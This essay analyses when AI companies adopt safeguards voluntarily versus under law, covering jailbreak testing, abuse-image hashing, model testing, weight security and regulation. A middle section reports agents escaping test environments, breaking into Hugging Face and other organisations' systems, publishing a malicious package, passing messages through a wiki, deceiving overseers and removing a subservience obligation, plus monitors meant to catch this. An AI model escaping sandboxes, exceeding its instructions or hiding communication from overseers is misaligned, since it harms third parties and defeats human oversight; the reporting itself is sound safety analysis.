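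On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. In the month before the release, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, and did not find one. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

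Besides the stated reason for withholding the model, there are two possible commercial ones. The first is that calling a model too dangerous to release is excellent advertising. It probably did help Anthropic, since organisations lobbied hard for access, but it doesn't explain why the company later shipped filters that annoyed paying customers. The second is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and Fable 5 cost $10, so having a cheaper model may have made the general release easier. But Anthropic released Fable 5 before it had enough capacity to promise subscribers permanent access, and it would probably have waited longer if capacity had been the main obstacle.

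Anthropic still released Mythos 5, the version without Fable 5's hacking filters, only to Glasswing partners. Identity checks had largely replaced withholding by October, when Anthropic included newer Mythos models in its Cyber Verification Program. An independent researcher with a paid plan could then apply for a capability that had been limited to about 50 organisations six months earlier.

### Pledges to pause and what rivals do

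No law required Anthropic to hold Mythos back, and the company had recently weakened its own promises. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The February 2026 version promises a delay only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. When Anthropic withheld Mythos in April, it cited the model's hacking ability and the state of its safeguards rather than that promise. A company may therefore do more or less than its pledges say.

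People call OpenAI's clause about rivals' unsafe releases a *marginal-risk* clause because it concerns only the danger that one more model would add. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, withholding a similar one may prevent little harm and lose the company customers.

The weakness is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose one unsafe model creates a 5% chance of a serious attack each year, and each further model adds one percentage point. Four more companies could each truthfully say they had added only one point, but the chance would have risen to 9%. The company deciding whether a rival's model is unsafe also has a conflict of interest, because it profits from deciding that it is.

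OpenAI's and Anthropic's conditions differ, but both offer the least protection in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut safety work. Anthropic promises to delay only while it has a lead, and OpenAI can lower its requirements when a competitor takes more risk. As the second section described, Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from pause pledges.

The same reasoning can affect how companies rank failures in their safeguards. After the June shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Such a scale helps engineers fix the worst problems first, but a jailbreak's score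 on the first criterion would fall whenever a rival released a stronger unprotected model.

The EU's AI Office discussed marginal-risk clauses with companies on 17 July 2026, at a meeting about the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. According to Uuk, the Office said that the clauses should apply only in exceptional circumstances and that companies would need appropriate evidence and procedures. OpenAI already promises to confirm the change in risk and announce any adjustment, which covers part of this. The Office's position isn't a court ruling, but companies in the EU can't safely assume that they may act recklessly because a rival has.

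## Safeguards that users do not see

Users can't leave over a safeguard they never notice, so R in the earlier inequality should be close to zero for these measures. Companies generally ship them without a law when they are cheap and also protect the company, as with checking uploads for known images of child abuse. Even so, companies often wait for a law when a measure takes weeks, ties up engineers, slows research or mainly protects people who aren't customers.

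### Matching uploads against known abuse images

Child protection organisations keep lists of *hashes*, short digital fingerprints of abuse images that investigators have already identified. A company calculates the hash of each picture a user uploads and compares it with the list. In one simple method, software shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, which gives 64 ones and zeros. A resized copy might differ from the original in two or three places, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. Companies use more elaborate hashes that work on a similar principle. After a match, the company can block the picture, close the account and report the user.

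Calculating a hash takes far less computing than answering a question, and few users trigger a match. The company gains a lot, because distributing abuse images is a serious crime and hosting them would be a scandal. Victims benefit too, since matching stops some copies from spreading. American law requires online services to report the abuse images they know about but doesn't require them to search. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that say they search voluntarily.

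Outsiders can't easily test the matching, because possessing the test images would be a crime. They can count the reports a company sends to the authorities, but a low number could mean few offenders or a poor search. None of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covers matching, so readers can't tell from the index how many of its nine companies do it. Matching also misses new pictures because they aren't on any list, so it would not have stopped Grok from generating them.

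### Monitoring accounts for misuse

A request filter checks a single exchange, while account monitoring looks for patterns over time. One request for a polite email from a bank is harmless, but an account used to request 300 of them in different languages may belong to a fraudster. Software flags such accounts, and specialists investigate and decide whether to close them. The company pays for the specialists and for storing the records. Users give up some privacy, because the company has to keep some conversations and let staff read them.

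Monitoring protects the company as well as potential victims. Anthropic used monitoring to trace the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that it said Chinese competitors had used to copy Claude. This helps explain why leading companies pay for investigators even though no law specifically requires them to.

The public learns about this work mainly from the companies. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with regularly reporting the malicious uses it has disrupted. These reports cover cases that OpenAI caught and chose to publish, so they don't show how much it missed. Companies also can't monitor criminals who run open-weight models, which include many of DeepSeek's and Mistral's, on their own computers, because there is no account to watch.

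### Testing before release

Before releasing a model, developers check whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it could escape human control. They often test a version without safety training, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tried to get help with weapons from Claude Opus 4.7. They found the model strong at combining published research but weak at anything that needed a new approach. Anthropic concluded that the model needed at least the ASL-3 safeguards.

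Testing costs money mainly because it takes time. If a new model would add 5% to the yearly revenue of the hypothetical chatbot company from the first section, three weeks of delay would cost nearly €6 million in sales. Testing can spare the company a scandal, but most of the people who would suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic aren't its customers.

The Future of Life Institute's experts graded each company's risk assessment and information sharing using evidence available by 3 June 2026. The scale was absolute, and an A for risk assessment required comprehensive tests, independent review and no serious potential for harm.

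| Company | Model | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | D− | D | Not specified |
| Z.ai | GLM 5 | F | D | None, according to the company |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | F | D | No public mention |
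| DeepSeek | V4 | F | D− | No public mention |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | F | D− | No public mention |

"No public mention" doesn't prove that a company did no testing, but customers have no way to tell the difference.

No company, including those with the best grades, had run the most demanding test, a *human uplift trial*, on the models in the table. In such a trial, researchers give some people access to the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups do at steps towards something dangerous. This is the most direct measure of how much the model adds, but it is slow and needs many participants.

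Outside testers also depend on the companies they test. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay them, though both say payment never depends on the results. Each company has the final say on what its safety report includes about the tests. OpenAI told the institute that the longest continuous access it gave any tester was more than two weeks and at most three.

Companies' rewards for finding flaws show whom they want to protect. xAI pays up to $20,000 for a critical conventional security flaw, which hurts the company and its customers, for example by exposing customers' data. Its programme excludes problems with how its models behave, such as giving dangerous advice, which may hurt strangers. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards on all five questions in a biology set, and Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a similar discovery. Both companies require participants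 to sign confidentiality agreements, so the public may never learn what the participants found.

Testing completed before a model's public release may still finish after thousands of employees have started using it. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad use inside the company, while Meta said its outside tests were complete before that stage. OpenAI acknowledged that internal use becomes risky as models get better at hacking, and said it was speeding up work on tests and safeguards for internal use.

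### Protecting model weights

Companies limit who can access a model's weights and how quickly data can leave their systems, to make the weights harder to steal. If the weights take up one terabyte and outgoing traffic can't exceed 10 megabytes a second, copying them takes about 28 hours, which gives security staff time to notice.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of the work a company sets aside to build such safeguards. In early April, the company began a security drive that took priority over other work, including research. It blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product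 features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

Anthropic had strong commercial reasons for this security effort, because the weights are among its most valuable assets and it expected Mythos to attract well-resourced attackers. EU law already required adequate security for the most capable models, but it didn't require an effort on this scale. The public also benefits, since a stolen copy of Mythos would be a highly effective hacking tool.

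It's hard to say how many other companies do the same, because most publish so little about weight security that the White House signatories averaged 17% on it. A customer choosing between two chatbots has almost no evidence about which company's model weights would be harder to steal.

### Publishing safety reports

A safety report, often in the form of a model card, costs less than the tests it describes, but it can give rivals useful information and provide evidence for lawsuits. Customers, researchers and regulators benefit from it. Anyone can check whether a report exists, but it is much harder to check whether it is complete. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that leading developers were disclosing less, and that independent tests did not always confirm what developers reported.

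Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shows how a report can omit something without outsiders noticing. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether the released version of their latest flagship model was the same one that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind chose the answer that it had changed the model further but had described all the changes in its documentation. But its comment said that the model card summary for 3.1 Pro did not mention them.

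Google replied that these were "very minor fine-tuning changes" and that it gives more detail in full reports, such as the one for Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considered its last "new" flagship under its safety framework. Small late changes may well be harmless, but readers of the model card didn't know about them, and the public found out only because an outside organisation asked.

### AI agents inside the companies

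AI companies increasingly use their own models as *agents*, which carry out long tasks such as writing software with little supervision. These agents can reach internal systems that ordinary users can't. OpenAI told the institute that it uses another advanced model to review its internal coding agents' conversations, including their reasoning. That model raises an alert if the agents' actions seem to go against a user's intent or company policy. Using one advanced model to monitor another takes a lot of computing power, and customers don't see the result.

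METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* provides some evidence that monitoring is worth the money. In 25 of the incidents, an agent exceeded its instructions and was deceptive. But no agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased its records, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if the company had applied it. The list relies mostly on what companies publish, so there may be worse cases that are not publicly known.

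METR also had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

A series of disclosures in 2026 showed how late outsiders can learn about failures:

| What happened | When the public learned | What led to the disclosure |
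|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face | 21 July | OpenAI treated it as a security breach |
| Claude models broke into three organisations' systems, starting in April | 30 July | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board | Early September | A news report |
| OpenAI observed six more cases over six months | 16 September | OpenAI introduced a reporting framework |

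The Hugging Face breach happened during a safety test. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment, ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model available only inside the company. OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It published the report on 26 August, the same day as reports by two independent research firms, but some matters remained undisclosed (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

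Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six in which Claude broke into real systems. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was online.

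Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting its review, but the earliest had happened about three months before. The first two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic was already monitoring its internal coding agents, but for test runs it generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. It doesn't say how large the sample was. A random check of 10% of the runs would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs involved, and a check of 1% about a 6% chance.

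The wiki case, by contrast, became public through a news report. SiliconANGLE explains that OpenAI put the Hugging Face breach through its usual process for security incidents but regarded the wiki activity as another example of *misalignment*, meaning model behavior that developers did not intend. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said the case resembled examples it had already shared. How OpenAI classified an event therefore helped determine when outsiders heard about it. According to CTech, OpenAI did not immediately explain why it had waited for the news report to discuss the case.

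OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September, with six reports about the previous six months. Forlini (2026) noted in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that one report involved an agent removing an "obligation to be subservient". The framework is voluntary, and some safety researchers had already told Fortune (2026) that they doubted a voluntary system would be enough.

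The companies accepted major disruption to their work once the failures were public. OpenAI paused some model work and delayed its Astra model. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. It also built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had taken some disruptive steps earlier, including freezing changes to its training environments for about a month in April. But it did not add the monitoring that could have stopped the break-ins until after they had happened.

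### Why good work earns little trust

Customers can't reward a company for a safeguard they can't observe. Suppose a testing programme costs €6 million a year and would bring in €10 million in extra profit if every customer could confirm that it worked. If only one customer in ten can confirm it, the programme brings in €1 million and the company loses €5 million. Cutting the programme saves €6 million, and most customers never find out. In the inequality, the safeguard barely affects R, but B is too small to cover C.

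Honest reporting can make a careful company look worse. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents. One reviews all its records and publishes the nine incidents it finds, while the other reviews a tenth of its records and publishes the one it finds. A reader who compares the published numbers will trust the less careful company more.

Companies also decide how to describe their own failures. On 30 July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", which suggested that the test setup was mostly to blame. A month later, it said that the incidents also reflected two alignment problems: the models had explained away evidence that the targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic deserves credit for revising its account, but outsiders didn't have the records it was based on.

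Independent inspection can help check safeguards that users don't see. Four companies let METR examine internal models and information that the public can't see, and Anthropic said it was planning an independent review of the July incidents with METR. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had recommended that developers keep activity logs and details of the tools an agent used, so that investigators could request them. But as long as access is voluntary, a company with something to hide can refuse it.

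### What the law has added

Since 2 August 2025, the EU has had rules for *general-purpose* models, which can perform many kinds of task. All providers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties and commits signatories to testing that is at least state of the art.

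Kroet reports in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* that twenty-six companies were among the first to sign, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Meta declined, claiming that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The law binds all of these companies whether or not they signed, with the same maximum fines as Article 50. So far, whether a company signed has been a poor guide to its testing. Mistral, which signed, got an F for risk assessment, lower than Meta's D+.

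California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety report before or when they release a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require outside testing, so a company could comply by reporting that there was none. The words "substantially modified" could also lead to disputes like the one over Gemini 3.1 Pro, because a company may consider an update too minor to need a new report.

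New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill was not specific enough, and the state amended it to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and creates an oversight office, according to the National Law Review. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states require identical frameworks and safety reports.

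The laws differ in how much they changed:

| Duty | Where it applies | What companies did before | How much was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York | Twelve had published one by late 2025 | Little for those twelve |
| Publish a safety report with a new frontier model | California, New York | Leaders usually did, sometimes with gaps | A deadline and required contents |
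| Test the most capable models | EU | Leaders tested, while others published little | Little for leaders, possibly a lot for others |
| Protect the weights of those models | EU | Few published enough to judge | Unclear |
| Report serious incidents to the authorities | EU, California, New York | Companies mostly decided for themselves | A lot |

Incident reporting changed the most because state laws took the decision to report away from the companies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body if tests put a model above the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind said only that it would "aim to" share relevant information with governments in such a case. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for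 Frontier AI Models*. New York's reports must also state whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

These duties would not necessarily have revealed the 2026 incidents sooner. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that injures nobody may not qualify, and a company can't report an incident it hasn't found. California also keeps these reports out of public records, so a prompt report would have informed the state but not the company's customers.

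Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires independent audits. When the institute collected its evidence, almost no leading company had chosen to have its safety tests independently reviewed.

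## Which factors predict adoption without a law

AI companies shipped some safeguards on their own, others after lawsuits or investigations, and others only once a law had set a date. The inequality in the first section suggests several possible reasons for the difference, and comparing twelve decisions gives a rough test of which ones fit.

### Twelve decisions compared

The table answers six yes/no questions about each safeguard, as things stood when the company shipped it:

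- *Noticed cost:* Did users perceive a loss, or object when another company shipped the same safeguard?
- *Large direct cost:* Did it add at least 10% to the computing needed, or stop the company from selling a finished product to a large group of customers?
- *Harm to the company:* Without the safeguard, did the company risk prosecution, theft of its technology, or damages and disgrace over harm that people could trace to its product?
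- *Rivals had it:* Did a major competitor already have the same safeguard, or a close equivalent, on by default?
- *Law or lawsuit:* Had a lawsuit, official investigation, bill or law called for this safeguard or something close to it? General duties of care don't count.
- *Verifiable:* Could outsiders check the safeguard without the company's permission?

The outcome is "law" if the company said it was complying with a law, or if the launch closely matched a new law's text and date. It is "pressure" if the launch followed a lawsuit or official investigation into the harm in question. Everything else is "alone", including safeguards a company had pledged to ship. Question marks show doubtful entries.

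| Safeguard | Noticed cost | Large direct cost | Harm to the company | Rivals had it | Law or lawsuit | Verifiable | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking uploads for known abuse images (several companies) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No? | No | Alone |
| Anthropic's weapons filters, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | No | Yes | Alone |
| Google's text watermark, 2024 | Yes? | No | No? | No | Yes | No | Alone |
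| OpenAI's image credentials, 2024 | No | No | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Alone |
| OpenAI's ID checks on developers, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No? | Yes | Alone |
| Anthropic's withholding of Mythos Preview, 2026 | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Alone |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Pressure |
| OpenAI's age prediction, 2026 | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Pressure |
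| xAI's block on undressing real people, 2026 | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Pressure? |
| OpenAI's public image detector, 2026 | No? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Law? |
| Anthropic's text watermark, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Law |
| OpenAI's text watermark, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Law |

EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so a law was already coming when Google watermarked Gemini's text and OpenAI added credentials to its images. Google's watermark gets a doubtful "yes" for noticed cost because few of its users seem to have known about it, although Claude's users later complained about the same kind of watermark. The text watermarks get a "no" for direct cost. Anthropic says its version adds no tokens and doesn't change the model's price.

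### Counting the correct predictions

Each factor predicts whether a company will ship a safeguard on its own or wait for pressure or a law. For example, a company should wait if users notice the safeguard's drawbacks, and ship it on its own if they don't. Users noticed drawbacks in nine safeguards, and companies waited on five of those. Users noticed none in the other three, and companies shipped two of those on their own. This factor therefore correctly predicts 7 of the 12 cases.

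The last column covers whether the safeguard needed a law, which matters more to a legislator. The answer is "no" if companies adopted it without one, either on their own or after pressure. In both columns, the first number is how many predictions were correct when the answer was "yes", and the second is how many were correct when it was "no".

| Factor | If yes, the company should | Alone or waited? | Needed a law? |
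|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed cost | Wait | 5 + 2 = 7 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Large direct cost | Wait | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Harm to the company | Ship | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| Rivals had it | Ship | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Law or lawsuit | Wait | 6 + 4 = 10 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Verifiable | Ship | 4 + 2 = 6 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| Best score from making the same guess every time | | 6 | 9 |

### Noticed cost does little better than a coin

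Seven out of twelve is a poor score, because someone tossing a coin for each safeguard would do at least that well 39% of the time.

Some cases contradict the prediction that companies will adopt a safety measure voluntarily if it bothers few users and wait for a law if it bothers many. The clearest involve refusing users. With no law requiring it, Anthropic shipped filters that turned away paying customers, and OpenAI asked developers for passports. Google also shipped a text watermark while OpenAI was withholding the same kind of mark. In contrast, OpenAI's image detector bothered few users, but OpenAI released it only as California's deadline approached.

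OpenAI's text watermark is the best evidence that companies delay measures users would mind. A company survey had indicated that a watermark could reduce use of ChatGPT, and OpenAI held the watermark back until EU law applied. Images strengthen this evidence because they allow a comparison within the same company. OpenAI marked images, which few users minded, more than two years before it marked text. On the same web page, it cited trust in online media as its reason for marking images and compliance with the EU AI Act as its reason for marking text. But images are also technically easier to mark, so users' reactions aren't the only difference.

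Drawbacks that customers notice seem to stop a company from adopting a safety measure mainly when the company gets little in return. Anthropic's filters and OpenAI's ID checks annoyed customers but served the companies' interests, while a text watermark mostly helps people who may not be customers.

The score also depends heavily on the doubtful entries. If all three in the noticed-cost column changed, the factor would match ten outcomes instead of seven. A reader who thinks a cost isn't "noticed" until people complain about that particular product would change Google's entry and find the theory more convincing.

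### Competitors, liability and who benefits

Fear of losing users to rivals is a poor predictor of which safeguards companies adopt. If that fear were the main reason they hold back, they should adopt a safeguard once a rival has it, but that prediction is correct in only three of twelve cases. For example, Google added its watermark to Gemini in 2024, yet OpenAI and Anthropic didn't follow until 2026.

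The opposite prediction, that companies ship a safeguard on their own when no rival has it, is correct in nine cases. This doesn't mean a rival's example discourages them, because the first company to ship a safeguard has no rival to follow, and when a law makes all companies act at about the same time, most of them count as followers.

Liability may explain a narrower group of cases. Character.AI's ban, OpenAI's age prediction and xAI's block all followed legal action over harm to identifiable people who could point to the product that harmed them. A missing text watermark rarely harms anyone so directly.

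Companies responded to legal action at different speeds. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors about 13 months after the first lawsuit over a teenager's death, while OpenAI began predicting ages about five months after the Raine family sued. xAI introduced its broader block about two weeks after the French referral to prosecutors. xAI may have moved faster because it had to restrict only one feature, whereas Character.AI had to withdraw its main product from minors. But xAI also faced several governments at once, and three cases are too few to show which mattered more.

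The best predictor of whether a safeguard needs a law is who benefits from it. In seven of the twelve cases, the company itself was at serious risk without the safeguard, and none of those seven safeguards needed a law. Three of the other five did. Predicting that a safeguard needs a law only when the company is not at serious risk without it gives the right answer in ten cases, compared with nine for always predicting that no law is needed.

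The first group's perfect record is less reassuring because three of its seven safeguards arrived only after people had been hurt. The record also depends on attributing xAI's block to pressure. xAI said it was blocking the images where they were illegal, so the block could also reasonably be labeled "law". Using the factor would then give nine correct predictions, compared with eight from always guessing "no law".

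An expected law or lawsuit has the highest score for predicting whether companies waited, but the coding almost guarantees this. A safeguard could be coded as waiting only if there was pressure or a law to wait for, so one with no lawsuit or law in sight could only be coded "alone". The factor could lose points only where a company shipped a safeguard alone although a law was coming, as Google did with text and OpenAI did with images.

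Better evidence for the influence of law comes from where OpenAI turned on its text watermark and when it released its image detector. An approaching law can even delay adoption, since a company that waits for the official standard doesn't risk building a watermark that fails to meet it. Askell and colleagues list "more regulatory certainty" among the advantages of entering a market late.

The remaining two factors add little. Direct cost correctly predicts five outcomes. Its misses include text watermarks, which companies did not adopt voluntarily even though they were cheap, and Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold a finished model despite the cost. Verifiability correctly predicts six, no better than guessing.

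### What twelve cases can't settle

All twelve safeguards in the table eventually shipped. Safeguards that companies considered and quietly dropped have no launch date to record, so the table doesn't show how often that happens and probably makes voluntary adoption look more common than it is. OpenAI's text watermark would have gone unnoticed if the Wall Street Journal hadn't obtained internal documents in 2024.

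The cases aren't independent either. OpenAI accounts for five of the twelve and Anthropic for three, so a habit of one company's managers could look like a general rule. The same law prompted both of the text watermarks that didn't ship voluntarily.

Laws often copy what leading companies already do, as California's SB 53 did with safety frameworks. A researcher would therefore classify the same measure as a successful mandate or as voluntary adoption depending on whether they started with the law or with the companies.

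Companies' motives are mostly private, and anyone coding these cases already knows how they turned out, so it is easy to settle doubtful entries in favour of a preferred theory. If the two doubtful entries for harm to the company changed from "no" to "yes", that factor would correctly predict the need for a law in all twelve cases. In a fairer test, several people would code new safeguards before the outcomes are known.

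### Self-regulation to prevent a law

Economists have studied similar behaviour among polluters. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a contest between companies and consumers who could campaign for regulation. Because campaigning is expensive for consumers, companies can prevent it by voluntarily doing enough that a law is hardly worth campaigning for.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a law would bring consumers benefits worth €10 million, and campaigning for it would cost them €4 million. Without voluntary action by companies, consumers gain a net €6 million by campaigning. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth €7 million, a law would add only €3 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. Consumers then don't campaign, and companies avoid providing the last €3 million worth of protection. If campaigning cost €9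 million, voluntary measures worth just over €1 million would be enough to prevent a campaign.

The model predicts that companies will do more when their opponents are better organised. Maxwell and colleagues tested this on releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in conservation group membership to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases more when the threat increased.

Among AI companies, Character.AI's ban fits this model best, since it came while lawmakers were pressing for stricter rules. Text watermarks in Europe also fit, because once the EU had passed the AI Act, adding them voluntarily could no longer prevent a requirement, so companies had less reason to act early. The table's "law or lawsuit" column combines bills that companies might still stop with laws that have a fixed date, which this model would treat separately.

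Besides preventing a law, companies may act voluntarily to avoid future liability, deter boycotts, attract less scrutiny from regulators, or encourage stricter standards that raise rivals' costs (Innes and Sam 2008). Companies with the last motive want a law, which may be why OpenAI backed a ballot measure on chatbots. The EU's code of practice offers signatories something close to reduced scrutiny from regulators.

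Lyon, who also worked on the model of self-regulation, wrote that a sudden shift to voluntary environmental protection seemed "strange, if not downright suspicious". He also considered a more innocent explanation, that pollution is a sign of inefficient production, so companies save money by reducing it. Anthropic's newer filters are a partial parallel because they protect the public at less expense to the company.

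### Cooperation between rivals

Askell and colleagues start from the companies' relations with one another instead of the threat of a law. They describe a game in which each of two developers either invests enough in safety ("cooperates") or doesn't ("defects"). A company's payoff depends on what both do:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | *a* | *b* |
| Company defects | *c* | *d* |

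If the company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

A company is more likely to cooperate when it trusts its rival more (a higher *p*), gains more when both cooperate (*a*), loses less by cooperating alone (*b*), gains less by exploiting a cooperative rival (*c*), or suffers more when both defect (*d*).

Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 0, *c* is 12 and *d* is 4. Even a company that is certain its rival will cooperate does better by defecting, since 12 is more than 10, so trust alone can't solve the problem. Now add a fine of 3 for any company that defects, which lowers *c* to 9 and *d* to 1. The company should then cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. The fine doesn't have to outweigh every advantage of defecting, because it makes cooperating the better choice for a company that trusts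 its rival enough.

Under this model, a rival's example may not be enough to persuade a company to adopt a safeguard. When Google watermarked Gemini's text, OpenAI could be sure that at least one rival had cooperated, but it still had a reason to hold back if it expected to gain users who disliked watermarks. Companies also can't respond to a rival's safeguards if they can't see them, which is why Askell and colleagues recommend opening more of AI development to oversight.

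The game is simpler than the real market. Safety investment comes in degrees, and companies may break an agreement by accident or disagree about what it requires. Askell and colleagues also point out that companies interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because they can reward or punish each other later.

Under the first model, companies lose their reason for restraint if the threat of a law disappears, even if all their rivals are behaving well. Under the second, they may continue to show restraint as long as they trust one another and gain enough from cooperating. The retreat from pledges to pause development is some evidence against the second model, although companies that retreat may have lost trust in their rivals, which would be consistent with it.

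Askell and colleagues compare two older schemes that suggest self-regulation works best alongside government regulation. One is Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry. The other is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which nuclear operators set up to inspect plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful penalties. The EU's codes of practice resemble the nuclear scheme in that a legal duty backs them, while the White House pledges are closer to Responsible Care.

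### Seat belts before and after the mandate

American carmakers faced a similar decision about seat belts. Time reported in the early 1960s that Ford had promoted belts in the mid-1950s but gave up when the public didn't respond. By the early 1960s, every carmaker offered them as an optional extra, at prices from $16.80 on a Ford to $21.50 on a Cadillac.

Seat belt installation grew as states began to pass laws. In 1963, the trade magazine Automotive Fleet published figures for factory-installed belts in several makes, and its *Hotline News* published an estimate for all new cars that also counted belts fitted by dealers.

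| Year | Laws requiring belts in new cars | New cars with belts |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Wisconsin's, starting with 1962 models | 3% at American Motors |
| 1962 | Wisconsin's in force | 13% at American Motors, and more than 15% of all cars including dealer-fitted belts |
| 1963 | Three states' in force, with others passed | About 20% at American Motors, Ford and Chevrolet |
| 1968 | Federal standard from 1 January | Belts required in all new cars |

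Carmakers were moving to make seat belts standard well before the federal rule. In early 1963, the industry was discussing belts as standard equipment from 1964, at an estimated $75 million a year, or about $11 for each car built in 1962. Ford had reportedly made the proposal, and some competitors thought it wanted to offset bad publicity from its motor racing. Lewis (1965) reported in *Report From the Editor* that Chrysler was about to make rear belts standard too, and that Ford and American Motors had announced the same for their 1966 models. But by 1963 fifteen states and the District of Columbia had already passed laws requiring belts, so a carmaker might have found it easier to build one version for everyone, like Anthropic with its worldwide watermark.

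Sales of optional seat belts were a poor measure of how much buyers objected to them. At other car companies, only about one buyer in five chose factory belts. Studebaker put belts in all its new cars and added the price, but buyers could have them taken out and get the money back. Its president said that so few asked that the company didn't bother to keep figures. Similarly, even if few business customers switch on OpenAI's text watermark, most might leave it on if it were the default.

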